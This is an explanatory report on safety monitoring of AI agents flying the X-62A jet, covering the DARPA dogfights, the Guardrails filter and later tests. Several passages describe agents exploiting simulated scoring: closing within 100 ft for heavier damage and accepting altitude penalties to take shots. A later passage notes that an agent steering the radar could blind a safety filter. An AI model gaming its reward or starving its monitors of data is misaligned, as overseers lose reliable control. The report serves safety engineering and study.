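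Boeing has continued to use people as an independent check. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the company demonstrated learned taxi and runway-safety systems in a project with EASA, using a Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. Boeing (2025) explains that pilots in its taxi tests there would constantly monitor the aircraft and its surroundings, as they do when an autopilot is flying.

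## AI agents fly and dogfight in the X-62A, 2020 to 2023

Boeing's collision avoidance network planned more than six minutes of flight at once, so a monitor could check the whole route before the aircraft followed it. In a dogfight, two fighters turn hard at close range, each trying to point its gun at the other, and the controller has to change its commands too often for a monitor to check a whole route in advance. DARPA made dogfighting the test problem for its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, which began in 2019. The agency wanted pilots to trust an AI agent with the close fighting while they commanded several aircraft.

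By September 2023, ACE's agents had flown a full-size fighter against another fighter with a pilot aboard. Their aircraft was VISTA, which the Air Force had renamed the X-62A in 2021.

### A 5–0 win without training rules

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest among eight teams whose AI agents flew a simulated F-16. Each team had spent less than a year on its agent. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the tournament and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, in all five of their fights.

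Heron's agent would turn straight towards its opponent, fire its gun head-on and veer away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the agent sometimes came within 100 ft of a collision, whereas pilots in training normally have to stay 500 ft apart and may not attack head-on. The distance rule prevents accidents and keeps an attacker from flying into the wreckage of its target. Because Banger began by following the usual rules, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, the score partly reflects a difference in rules. The pilot lasted longer in later rounds after trying to adapt to the agent's methods, but never fired a shot.

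In Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), Justin Mock of DARPA credits the agent with "superhuman aiming ability". It probably helped that the simulator supplied the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise, as described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023). Agents could also move the simulated stick, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. The same paper describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which finished second and also beat an F-16 pilot 5–0.

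An agent damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone ahead of the nose, at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 ft. The damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500.

A shot from 500 ft therefore did five times as much damage as one from 2,500 ft, which encouraged agents to get close. Lockheed Martin's agent consisted of three trained networks and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. Only one of the three lost points in training for getting too close, and only when it approached from behind. The other two learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

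The simulator had an altitude floor of 1,000 ft. An aircraft that descended below it lost the fight, and one of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day. To keep its agent above the floor, Lockheed Martin's team subtracted points in training for flying low. The penalty was almost nothing at 1,400 ft, 2 points at 1,300 ft and nearly 4 points at 1,200 ft. But two of the three networks earned about 3 points for a clear shot, so they scored more by taking one at 1,300 ft than by staying higher without one.

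A penalty like this makes violations rarer but does not prevent them entirely. An early version of the agent lost 7 of its 300 evaluation fights by hitting the floor. The version the team entered in the final lost none that way, but an agent with a violation rate of about 1 percent could still complete 300 fights without a violation.

### What the agents needed before a real flight

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports a 2024 briefing by Ryan Hefron, DARPA's manager for ACE. Hefron said the simulations had not included rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The team added these rules before the live flights.

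This and the magazine's 2020 report that Heron's agent stayed within the F-16's g limits can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A simulated flight control system can cap the load at about 9 g, as on a standard F-16, without accounting for the extra stress of rolling and pulling at the same time. The X-62A also has a lower limit of 6.8 g when its experimental system is engaged, so an agent that had learned to use the full 9 g would have caused a safety trip.

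Shield AI, one of the companies that developed agents for ACE, describes some of the other limits in *Autonomy for the World*. These were "knock-it-off" criteria, meaning that an engagement stopped when an aircraft broke one.

| Limit | AlphaDogfight simulation, 2020 | X-62A flight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest altitude | 1,000 ft, below which an aircraft lost | 10,000 ft, below which the engagement stopped |
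| Closest distance | No rule, and the winner came within about 100 ft | 1,000 ft |
| Load | Whatever the simulated F-16 could pull | Structural limits, and no more than 6.8 g |
| Head-on gun attacks | Allowed | Subject to combat training rules |

The higher floor leaves much more time to recover. A jet in a 45-degree dive at 600 mph loses about 620 ft of altitude per second. If both floors are measured from the ground, the jet would hit the ground less than two seconds after crossing the simulator's floor, but about 16 seconds after crossing the flight-test floor. The extra time matters on the X-62A because the jet recovers only gradually after a safety trip.

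Shield AI trained its agents by reinforcement learning in millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents. Before an agent could fly, the company expected it to win more than 90 percent of the fights it started with an advantage and lose fewer than 10 percent of those it started on the defensive. Engineers also scored how smoothly it moved the controls and how it managed g-forces. They then ran the agent on aircraft hardware on the ground.

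According to a Department of Defense statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, the team trained and tested the agents for compliance with limits on the flight envelope, rules for avoiding the ground and other aircraft, and combat training rules such as keeping a clear line of fire. The team did this "in advance of formal verification methods", so the agents' compliance was tested but not proved.

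Moving a network to a different computer can also change how it flies. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks with identical inputs on two types of graphics processor, and the outputs differed by about one part in a million. The agent issued 50 commands a second, and the differences sometimes built up enough to turn a win into a loss. The team reduced the problem by cutting the aircraft's state to six decimal places and the agent's commands to two. Results from the training computer may therefore not carry over exactly to the aircraft, even with the same software.

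### From an agent's command to the control surfaces

In 2022, the Air Force finished upgrading the jet with three software systems. Calspan supplied a new version of the VISTA Simulation System, which makes the jet respond like another aircraft. Lockheed Martin supplied the Model Following Algorithm and the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), which connects an agent to the rest of the aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) says SACS uses a mission computer called the "Einstein Box".

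Model following is a more flexible way to imitate an aircraft than choosing feedback gains for one flight condition. The computers simulate the aircraft that they want to imitate, then move the control surfaces so that the real jet matches the simulation. Take the earlier roll example, in which the F-16's roll rate p follows dp/dt = −ap + bδ and δ is the aileron deflection. If the simulated aircraft rolls at the rate p_m, a simple model-following controller commands

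δ = [ap + dp_m/dt + k(p_m − p)] / b.

Substituting this into the first equation shows that the difference between p_m and p shrinks at a rate set by k. Engineers make the jet imitate a different aircraft by replacing the simulation that produces p_m. For the agents' first flights, the jet imitated an ordinary F-16.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, trace commands through SACS for software that they tested on the jet in 2024. An ACE agent may have sent its commands in a different form, but it used the same module. Combined with the wiring that Thurling and Landers showed in 2001, the path looks like this:

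1. SACS sends the agent the aircraft's current state.
2. The agent requests a maneuver, for example a 4 g pull and a certain roll rate.
3. SACS converts the load into a pitch rate. In level flight with the wings level, that rate is g(n − 1)/V, so a 4 g pull at 200 m/s becomes about 8.4 degrees per second. The roll rate needs no conversion.
4. The simulation software calculates how far each control surface must move.
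5. The F-16's own flight control computer receives these commands and drives the actuators.

The cutoff is at step 5, where the flight control computer can stop accepting the simulation system's commands and go back to the F-16's normal control laws. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) reports that the 2022 upgrade kept this arrangement.

Because the cutoff comes so late in the chain, it can remove a bad command whether the cause was a poor choice by the agent, a conversion error in SACS, or an inaccuracy in the simulated aircraft. It would not remove a fault in the actuators or the F-16's flight control computer, but those parts belonged to the basic aircraft and the AI teams did not reprogram them.

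### Why teams could change an agent within hours

VISTA's original safety trips respond to the aircraft's state, not to how the agent works, so engineers did not need to examine a new agent's network to know the trips would still apply. This let the Test Pilot School rate every test "low risk" even with what its chief test pilot, Gray, described to The Air Current as "completely unproven robots" at the controls.

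The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) attributes the speed of the work to the trip system. Its team could fly an agent, revise it using the flight data and fly it again within hours. *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* (Hatch, 2023) gives 14 hours as the shortest turnaround for an updated agent. Switching between prepared agents took minutes. Teams sometimes loaded an agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes after takeoff.

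DARPA also used the jet to skip a planned stage of testing, in which the agents would have flown a small propeller aircraft and a miniature jet before moving to larger aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) estimates that going directly to a full-size fighter saved a year or more. Going straight to a crewed jet would have been much harder to justify without the trips and a safety pilot.

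Official accounts call the software that the teams changed "flight-critical", while Thurling and Landers classed VISTA's simulation computers as not critical to flight safety. The two descriptions use "critical" in different senses. The new software controlled the jet's path whenever it was engaged, but the jet could survive a software failure because the flight control computer could disconnect the software.

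The "low risk" rating also needs qualifying, because it compares an agent's flight with a pilot's flight of the same kind, and ordinary F-16 flying includes practice dogfights. James Valpiani, the school's commandant, called dogfighting "inherently very dangerous" and pointed to dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades. A close pass between two fighters can therefore be rated low risk and still be dangerous.

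### Twelve flights against simulated opponents

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. AFRL counts 12 flights between December 1 and 16, shared by two programs. ACE's agents dogfought AI-controlled simulated opponents. Agents from AFRL's Autonomous Air Combat Operations program fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. Both programs' agents had to keep the real jet within its airspace boundaries.

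Four organizations flew agents for ACE: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. On each flight they ran several tests with different starting positions, opponents and simulated weapons. Hefron reported no major issues but did find "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA's announcement does not describe the differences.

Simulated opponents let the team test aggressive maneuvers without risking a midair collision. The jet's speed, load and altitude were real, so the agents could still exceed its structural limits or fly into the ground. The team gained nine months of experience with these risks before adding a second aircraft and the risk of collision.

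Accounts differ on how long the agents flew. Lockheed Martin refers at one point to a "17-plus hour flight", and Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* describes tests over a 17-hour period. Neither description fits 12 flights spread over two weeks. Seventeen hours is more plausibly the total flight time, which would average about 85 minutes per flight.

### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

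Over a couple of weeks in September 2023, the team flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. The agents first flew defensively, then attacked, and finally met the other jet nose to nose. Some fights started with one aircraft at a disadvantage.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came as close as 2,000 ft at 1,200 mph. Air & Space Forces Magazine says they flew at Mach 2, which is almost certainly wrong as the speed of either aircraft. The 1,200 mph figure must be their closing speed.

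Thurling and Landers give the X-62A's maximum speed with the experimental system engaged as 440 knots calibrated airspeed, a measure based on air pressure. That corresponds to about 660 mph, or Mach 0.93, at 20,000 ft, and only about Mach 1.65 even at the jet's ceiling of 50,000 ft. Two aircraft flying head-on at 600 mph each would close at 1,200 mph while staying within the limit. Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the AI-controlled jet flew at more than 550 mph in a similar engagement in May 2024.

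At a closing speed of 1,200 mph, two jets get 1,760 ft closer every second. Flying straight at each other, they would cover 2,000 ft in just over a second, but they never came closer than 2,000 ft, so they must have been passing to one side. If the agent had mistakenly turned towards the other jet in a level 4 g turn, it would have taken about four seconds to move 1,000 ft sideways and reach the 1,000 ft limit. The turn would have had to begin when the jets were about 7,000 ft apart.

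A 4 g turn is well inside the X-62A's limits on speed, load and angle of attack, so the monitors for those limits would not have stopped it. The Air Force has not said whether any of the jet's 200 or more monitored limits covers the distance to another aircraft. If none does, keeping the jets apart depended on the agent's training and the pilots in both jets.

Pilots' comments led to at least one change in that training. After early test flights, they found that Shield AI's agent approached too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to distance. Such a rule might allow 100 knots at 3,000 ft but only 50 knots at 1,500 ft. Engineers added the pilots' rule to the agent's training, and Shield AI reports that later flights were safer and the agent's aim more precise.

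### Do the 21 flights include the dogfights?

ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop, which cites the Department of Defense. Kohler gives the same total and adds that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software across those flights. I-Connect007's *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-Piloted X-62A VISTA* also lists the first dogfight and the 21 flights as achievements of the same period.

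Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reports that the agents completed 21 flights before the dogfights began, and repeats this in its reference page, *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*. The official version is more likely to be correct because its dates run through September, the month of the dogfights, and Kohler presents the number as a total. But the dates alone are not conclusive, since the 21st flight could have taken place early that month, before the dogfights.

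The 21 flights probably also include some or all of the 12 from December 2022. ACE made nine flights in 2023 if all 12 count toward the 21, and more if only ACE's share of the 12 counts.

The team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight. The agents came from several developers and kept changing, so the 21 flights repeatedly used the same trip system with many different controllers and can't be counted as 21 trials of one controller.

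### No takeovers reported, and no count of safety trips

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect an agent during the dogfights. Hefron said they had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either. DARPA claims that the agents broke no training rules during the campaign, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* cites a DARPA video that similarly claims the jet never violated human norms for safe flight.

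Shield AI's description is more cautious. The company made "near-zero safety violations" a top priority, which is a goal rather than a result and allows for a few violations. It may also have been counting violations in simulation. The overly aggressive gun approaches show that an agent could make a live engagement difficult without breaking any rule that DARPA counted.

The agents had an easier task than a pilot in combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The Air Force planned to add a radar later. An agent relying on a noisy radar could lose track of its opponent during a close pass, which these flights did not test.

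DARPA and the Air Force have withheld the results of the dogfights on national security grounds. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He was describing a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters and did not specify whether the wins came in simulation or in the air. Hefron has said that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, so Kendall's remark does not establish who won the September dogfights.

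The number of safety trips matters more for runtime assurance than the score, but neither DARPA nor the Air Force appears to have published that number. It cannot be worked out from the reports about pilots, because a trip disconnects the agent automatically, without the pilot touching the switch. A pilot does take control after a trip, so Hefron's statement might mean that there were no trips before the dogfights, or only that no pilot had to step in before the automatic system did. Gray, a safety pilot for ACE, described what a trip feels like, but he had also flown the aircraft in other programs and may have been describing a trip from one of those.

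The number of trips would measure how often the agents' training failed to keep them within limits and the trip system had to act. Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force* quotes Valpiani as saying that the X-62A can test immature software that "may perform poorly" while its crew is "never really at risk". The most direct evidence for that claim would be a count of trips, with the limit that caused each one and how far the jet went past it before recovering.

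## Software limits tested on the X-62A, 2024 to 2026

A safety trip protects the X-62A by ending the test, so the crew has to set up the test point again. This is a minor inconvenience if the controller rarely gets near a limit, but it hinders tests whose purpose is to fly close to one, such as along the edge of restricted airspace or just above an altitude floor.

In September 2024, the Test Pilot School flew a safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62A. Singletary and colleagues designed it to take control gradually as the aircraft nears a limit and to return control as the danger passes. The safety trips remained behind it as a second layer. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) had proposed a similar arrangement for a neural network on the same aircraft. The trips would define the envelope that the runtime assurance software had to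 stay within, and a simulated training run would end whenever the network caused a trip.

### How Guardrails blends two commands

Guardrails starts from a *safety function* h, which is positive when the aircraft is within a limit and zero at the limit. For an altitude floor, h is the aircraft's height above the floor. For a geofence, h is based on the time the aircraft would take to reach the fence. When several limits apply, h is the smallest of their values.

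The backup maneuver is a level 180-degree turn, made in whichever direction is shorter. Flying level keeps the aircraft from crossing the floor or ceiling, and turning takes it away from the fence. At a bank angle φ, a level turn requires a load factor of 1/cos φ and has a radius of V²/(g tan φ). At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the load is 2 g and the radius is about 2.35 km.

An aircraft flying straight at a fence must therefore start this turn at least 2.35 km away, or almost 12 seconds before it would cross, plus the time it needs to roll. An aircraft flying parallel to the fence can turn away at once, so it can safely be much closer. To account for this, Guardrails simulates the backup turn from the aircraft's current state and calculates

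h_I = the smaller of (lowest h during the simulated turn) and (h_b at its end).

The second term, h_b, checks that the turn is complete by the end of the simulation. A positive h_I means the aircraft can still make the turn with room to spare, and zero means it can only just make the turn.

The filter then combines the pilot's command with the backup's:

u = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, where λ = exp(−β · max(0, h_I)).

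Each command consists of a roll rate and a load. The constant β determines how close to the limit the backup starts to have a noticeable effect.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, h_I is in seconds and β is 0.5 per second. The pilot is rolling towards the fence at 20 degrees per second, and the backup would roll away from it at 10 degrees per second.

| h_I | λ | Blended roll command |
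|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.007 | 19.8°/s towards the fence |
| 2 s | 0.37 | 9.0°/s towards the fence |
| 0.5 s | 0.78 | 3.4°/s away from the fence |
| 0 s | 1 | 10°/s away from the fence |

The two commands cancel when h_I is about 0.8 seconds.

### Why the modeled aircraft stays within its limits

The aircraft can leave the safe region only if h_I falls below zero. When h_I reaches zero, λ is 1 and the pilot's command has no effect, so the aircraft begins the turn that the filter has just simulated. As with a switching system, that path has already been checked against every limit, so h_I does not become negative. The argument also requires that the aircraft can stay safe under the backup controller after completing the turn.

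The blend also avoids a difficult calculation because it needs only the value of h_I. An optimizing filter that used the same simulated turn would have to calculate how a small change in each of the eight state variables Guardrails uses would alter the turn, and that work grows quickly with the number of variables.

The drawback of Guardrails is that near a limit it weakens harmless commands as well as dangerous ones, because λ depends on the aircraft's state and not on the pilot's command. An optimizing filter would pass a harmless command unchanged.

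The proof applies to a simplified model of the aircraft, in which the jet is a point that flies exactly where its nose points, at constant speed in still air. Roll rate and load follow their commands with a simple lag.

### Five flights against a pilot trying to break the limits

The team completed 14 test points over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base between September 9 and 20, 2024. In these tests, pilots tried to exceed the limits. The altitude test began just under 21,000 ft, with a floor at 18,700 ft and a ceiling at 22,700 ft.

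| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled back hard on the stick | The commanded load stopped at 4 g, but the measured load went slightly over |
| Altitude floor and ceiling | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | The jet stayed between them but bounced gently up and down |
| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The jet turned parallel to the fence and stayed there |
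| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once, with the nose about 5 degrees down | The jet banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up, until the pilot took over |
| Geofence, floor and load | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one case for ten minutes | The jet respected the fence and floor, but the load again went slightly over |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate, but they count as successes the runs in which the load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The excess occurred because Guardrails enforced the load limit by capping the command instead of simulating a recovery. In the model, the load approaches the commanded value without passing it, so capping the command also caps the load. The real jet's response is more complicated and can overshoot. This did no harm at 4 g because the aircraft's own limit was 6.8 g, but engineers would need to add a margin before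 using the same method at a structural limit.

The blend caused the bouncing near the altitude limits. As the pilot pushed towards a limit, λ rose and the backup pushed the aircraft back. λ then fell, giving the pilot enough control to push again. A switching system can chatter similarly, but the bouncing here was mild. The team could have reduced it by giving the backup more control near the limit, but chose to preserve the pilot's share of control. In the altitude test, λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control.

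Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the altitude floor. Changing β alone would not fix both problems. In the earlier example, halving β raises λ at 2 seconds from 0.37 to 0.61, which makes the restraint on the pilot firmer but also makes it start earlier. Doubling β lowers λ to 0.14, which leaves the pilot freer for longer but makes the takeover more abrupt. A better backup maneuver might help with both problems.

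Limits can also conflict. In one run, the jet banked to 75 degrees to fly along the fence. Holding altitude at that angle takes about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. At a slightly steeper bank, the jet would have had to exceed that limit or lose altitude.

In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the model could not predict because it assumes constant speed. A slower aircraft turns more tightly at a given bank angle, which helps it avoid a fence. But if it becomes too slow, its wings cannot produce enough lift for a level turn, and the backup no longer works as simulated. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

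### A human supplied the commands

Guardrails is meant to supervise AI agents as well as people, but a human pilot gave the commands in all of these tests. The blending formula is the same for both, and a pilot who knows where a limit is and keeps pushing against it tests the software hard.

An agent could still cause problems that a pilot would not. The agents in DARPA's simulated dogfights could move the controls 50 times a second, and such rapid changes might produce larger overshoots than a pilot's inputs would. An agent that had never trained with the filter might also push against a limit indefinitely.

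Molnar, Kannan and colleagues had already tested a related filter in simulation, using a detailed model of the X-62A built from flight-test data (*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, 2024). A neural network trained by reinforcement learning held the jet's altitude, heading and speed while another aircraft approached on a collision course. The filter adjusted the network's throttle, roll and load commands, and the jet avoided the other aircraft.

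This was a single type of encounter, and the proof did not cover limits on load, angle of attack or control-surface movement. The simulation stopped if the jet broke any of these limits, so the engineers tuned the filter until the jet stayed within them. In the same paper, one version of the safety function left out the aircraft's roll angle, so the filter could change speed and pitch but could not turn. When the simulated aircraft approached a vertical fence, the filter slowed it to a stop in midair, which satisfied the mathematical condition but is impossible for a fixed-wing aircraft. Molnar and colleagues proposed using a backup maneuver that the aircraft can fly, which is the approach Guardrails took.

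### Have Remy: agents that dodge simulated missiles

AI agents flew the X-62A again in the fall of 2025 for a project called Have Remy. Students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, to train agents to evade missiles. The project mainly tested whether skills learned in simple simulations would carry over to a real jet.

According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random. This variation kept the agents from depending on the exact behavior of one simulated aircraft, and the engineers hoped the real jet's behavior would fall within the range the agents had experienced. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five reached the aircraft.

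The live tests took about half a dozen flights:

1. The crew of two took off by hand, with the agents loaded on a tablet connected to the jet.
2. They chose an agent and a missile scenario, then started the run from the tablet.
3. The agent flew the jet in response to a simulated missile.
4. The crew took over when the agent evaded the missile, was hit, or exceeded a safety limit.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, roughly 17 per flight. Engineers could reproduce the agents' real behavior in simulation, correct a problem and send an update to the aircraft within hours.

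The agents mostly flew recognizable maneuvers, such as weaving or rolling upside down and pulling. One agent, however, tried to go left by banking right and pushing the nose away from the turn. The crew floated in their seats under negative g as the jet went into a dive. James Wang, a flight test engineer on one of the flights, called the experience "extremely nauseating".

The X-62A's limits allow loads as low as −2.44 g, so a negative load is not necessarily a violation. Guardrails' lower limit of 0.2 g would have prevented the maneuver. The crew would have been more comfortable, but the limit would also have removed an option that might help an aircraft escape. The right limit may therefore differ between crewed tests and uncrewed aircraft.

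Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) quotes OJ Sanchez, the head of Skunk Works, as saying that the jet responded "in a tactically appropriate way to keep the pilot alive". Participants told Aerospace America that they had not aimed to avoid every missile, and that escape was impossible in some scenarios. They all considered the transfer from simulation successful.

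None of these accounts gives the share of missiles evaded or the number of runs that ended because an agent exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin also mentions new monitoring algorithms that measure how closely an agent's flying matches its performance in simulation. Such a monitor could in principle detect that an agent was in unfamiliar conditions before the agent reached a limit, but the company has not described how the algorithms work or how well they performed.

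### HAVE HEAT: intercepts guided by a real sensor

In April 2026, agents flew the X-62A using data from an onboard infrared sensor, the Legion Pod. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the pod tracked a live T-38 jet, and an agent used the data to fly into position for an intercept. The aircraft made 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. Integration and ground testing had taken three months.

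This partly answers the criticism that the 2023 dogfights had not used real-world sensors. It also introduces a new risk that an agent could misjudge distance and approach too fast or too close, because an infrared sensor detects the direction of a heat source but does not directly measure its distance. As in the dogfights, the flight-envelope limits would not catch this error.

Lockheed Martin calls the intercepts successful and says that its agents can act on sensor data "effectively and reliably". The published figures cannot establish reliability, because they omit how many intercepts the agents attempted. The company also has not published the closest distance between the jets, how often the pod lost its target, or whether the crew or the safety trips ever intervened. Some of this information may be secret, as the infrared data were classified.

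### HAVE HOLIDAYS and its "enhanced safety rules"

The school flew a second program, HAVE HOLIDAYS, in the same month. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that both programs first became public on August 4. A crew of two still flew the aircraft on an April 29 mission, according to a photo caption in Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

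InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), a secondhand report based on an Air Force statement, lists four parts:

- **HAVE BALLDROP:** an agent from an outside developer, produced through an Air Force Research Laboratory program.
- **HAVE THANKS:** open software that helps sensors recognize targets.
- **HAVE DREIDEL:** software from 3Laws Robotics that is meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits chosen by its operator.
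- **HAVE SANTA:** an IBM chip that ran many simulated flight paths in parallel.

The report describes the first of these as the jet's first agent from outside the program's traditional main contractors. Smaller companies, including Shield AI and EpiSci, had flown agents on the aircraft in 2022, so the claim can be true only in a narrow sense, such as the first on the jet's new mission computer.

HAVE DREIDEL matters most for runtime assurance. Kohler appears to be referring to it in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* with the phrase "enhanced safety rules" for autonomous vehicles. Andrew Singletary, lead author on the Guardrails paper, co-founded and runs 3Laws, so the software may well be a later version of Guardrails, though neither account confirms this.

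They also do not specify whether an AI agent supplied the commands during the test. If one did, the flights would have begun to address the largest gap left by the 2024 tests. The Air Force has not published which limits the software enforced, how often it intervened, or whether the jet exceeded any of them.

### A radar that agents could control

Both programs were preparation for the X-62A's Mission Systems Upgrade, which was still in progress in October 2026. The upgrade will add a PhantomStrike radar made by RTX, more computing power and modern data links. Kohler says in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* that the jet can take on more complex tests partly because of its 30 years of onboard safety protections. The school had planned to choose three research scenarios for flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, but a symposium in August 2026 produced more than 30 proposals, InternetUA reports.

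The radar could support a new kind of limit that keeps the jet away from other aircraft, which would require data on their positions. Singletary and colleagues suggest extending Guardrails to do this, with an evasive maneuver as the backup. When the Air Force asked companies about a radar in 2024, however, it wanted software agents to be able to control the sensor directly, including in ways that no human operator could, according to The Aviationist. If the filter relied on the same radar, an agent that pointed the radar at a target could leave the filter without data on an aircraft approaching from another direction. The filter would then need a separate source of traffic data, or the authority to override the agent's radar commands as well as its flight commands.

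## Safety pilots, test ranges and flight termination for AI-flown aircraft, 2022 to 2026

When an AI agent flies a full-size jet, test teams protect people with simulation, a safety pilot, a control room and reserved airspace, as well as safety trips and filters such as Guardrails. An uncrewed aircraft may also carry a flight termination system, which is an independent means of ending the flight. Extra layers help only to the extent that a single fault cannot defeat several at once.

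In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues studied a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman, either the X-62A or one of Calspan's Learjets, would carry a safety pilot.

### The layers in order of action

The table is based largely on the Have Leash design, with flight termination added for uncrewed aircraft. The reaction times are rough estimates, because Hobbs and colleagues left the operating rates for designers to set later.

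| Layer | What it can catch | How fast it acts | What it shares with other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and ground tests | Errors that appear in the scenarios tested | Before the flight | The aircraft model, which engineers may also use to train the agent |
| Rules inside the agent | Behavior that training penalized | With every command | The agent's own errors and its sensor data |
| Safety filter | Predicted collisions and boundary crossings | A fraction of a second | Position data |
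| Safety trips | Excessive speed, load or angle of attack | A fraction of a second, plus the recovery | The aircraft's sensors |
| Safety pilot | Anything the pilot notices | A few seconds | The instruments, but not the view outside |
| Control room | Problems visible in the data the aircraft transmits | Several seconds, by radio | The aircraft's position data and the pilot |
| Reserved airspace | Harm to outsiders | Always in effect | The navigation that keeps the aircraft inside |
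| Flight termination | An aircraft that nobody can control | Seconds, plus the fall | Ideally nothing |

Ground testing took much of the effort in DARPA's dogfighting program. Air Force test pilot Gregory Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, describes a progression from software simulation to simulation with flight hardware, and then to the X-62A. The planning took months and involved dozens of organizations. One team from the Air Force and MIT still trained and flew a new type of network within six months.

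Have Leash would also have used simulation in flight. At first, the lead aircraft would have been simulated, either by a computer or by a person flying a ground simulator. The wingman would have received its position as if it were real, so a collision would have harmed nobody. Some tests would have replaced the network with a scripted controller, so that engineers knew exactly which bad command the filter had to correct.

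Reserved airspace can contain other aircraft. Private pilots may fly in parts of the range over Edwards Air Force Base without contacting the test team, so Hobbs and colleagues wanted the safety pilot to take control whenever another aircraft came close.

### How Have Leash divides control

Hobbs and colleagues used a method in which analysts draw every controller and every signal between controllers. For each signal, the analysts ask what would happen if it were wrong, missing, early, late, or of the wrong duration. This can reveal how an accident could happen even when no part fails, for example if two parts rely on different assumptions.

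In the design, the network sends its command to a safety filter that prevents collisions and keeps the jet inside a geofence. The filtered command goes to a selector, which normally passes it to the aircraft. The trip system can use the selector to switch control to the safety pilot if the jet exceeds a limit or the pilot asks for control.

The trips cover quantities such as angle of attack, sideslip, speed and load. Hobbs and colleagues leave collision avoidance to the filter and the pilot, which suggests that the X-62A's trips would not have kept the jets apart in the 2023 dogfights either.

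Have Raider, an earlier project on the same aircraft, also tested automatic formation joining, but with a conventional controller. The project's collision avoidance software recorded when it would have acted but did not intervene, and the safety pilot was the main protection.

### A wingman that fails to slow down

In this invented example, the wingman is 1,000 ft behind the lead and closing at 60 ft/s. It can slow down by 6 ft/s each second and must stay at least 200 ft away, with both distances measured between the centers of the two aircraft. The network flying the wingman should now slow it down, but it doesn't.

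1. Engineers have already run the planned scenarios in simulation. The error gets past them if it appears only in a situation they did not run, or if the simulated jet slows down more easily than the real one.
2. Training should have discouraged the fast approach. Hobbs and colleagues wanted the wingman to close at less than 10 ft/s when it was between 100 and 300 ft away. But a training penalty cannot correct the network once it is making the mistake in flight.
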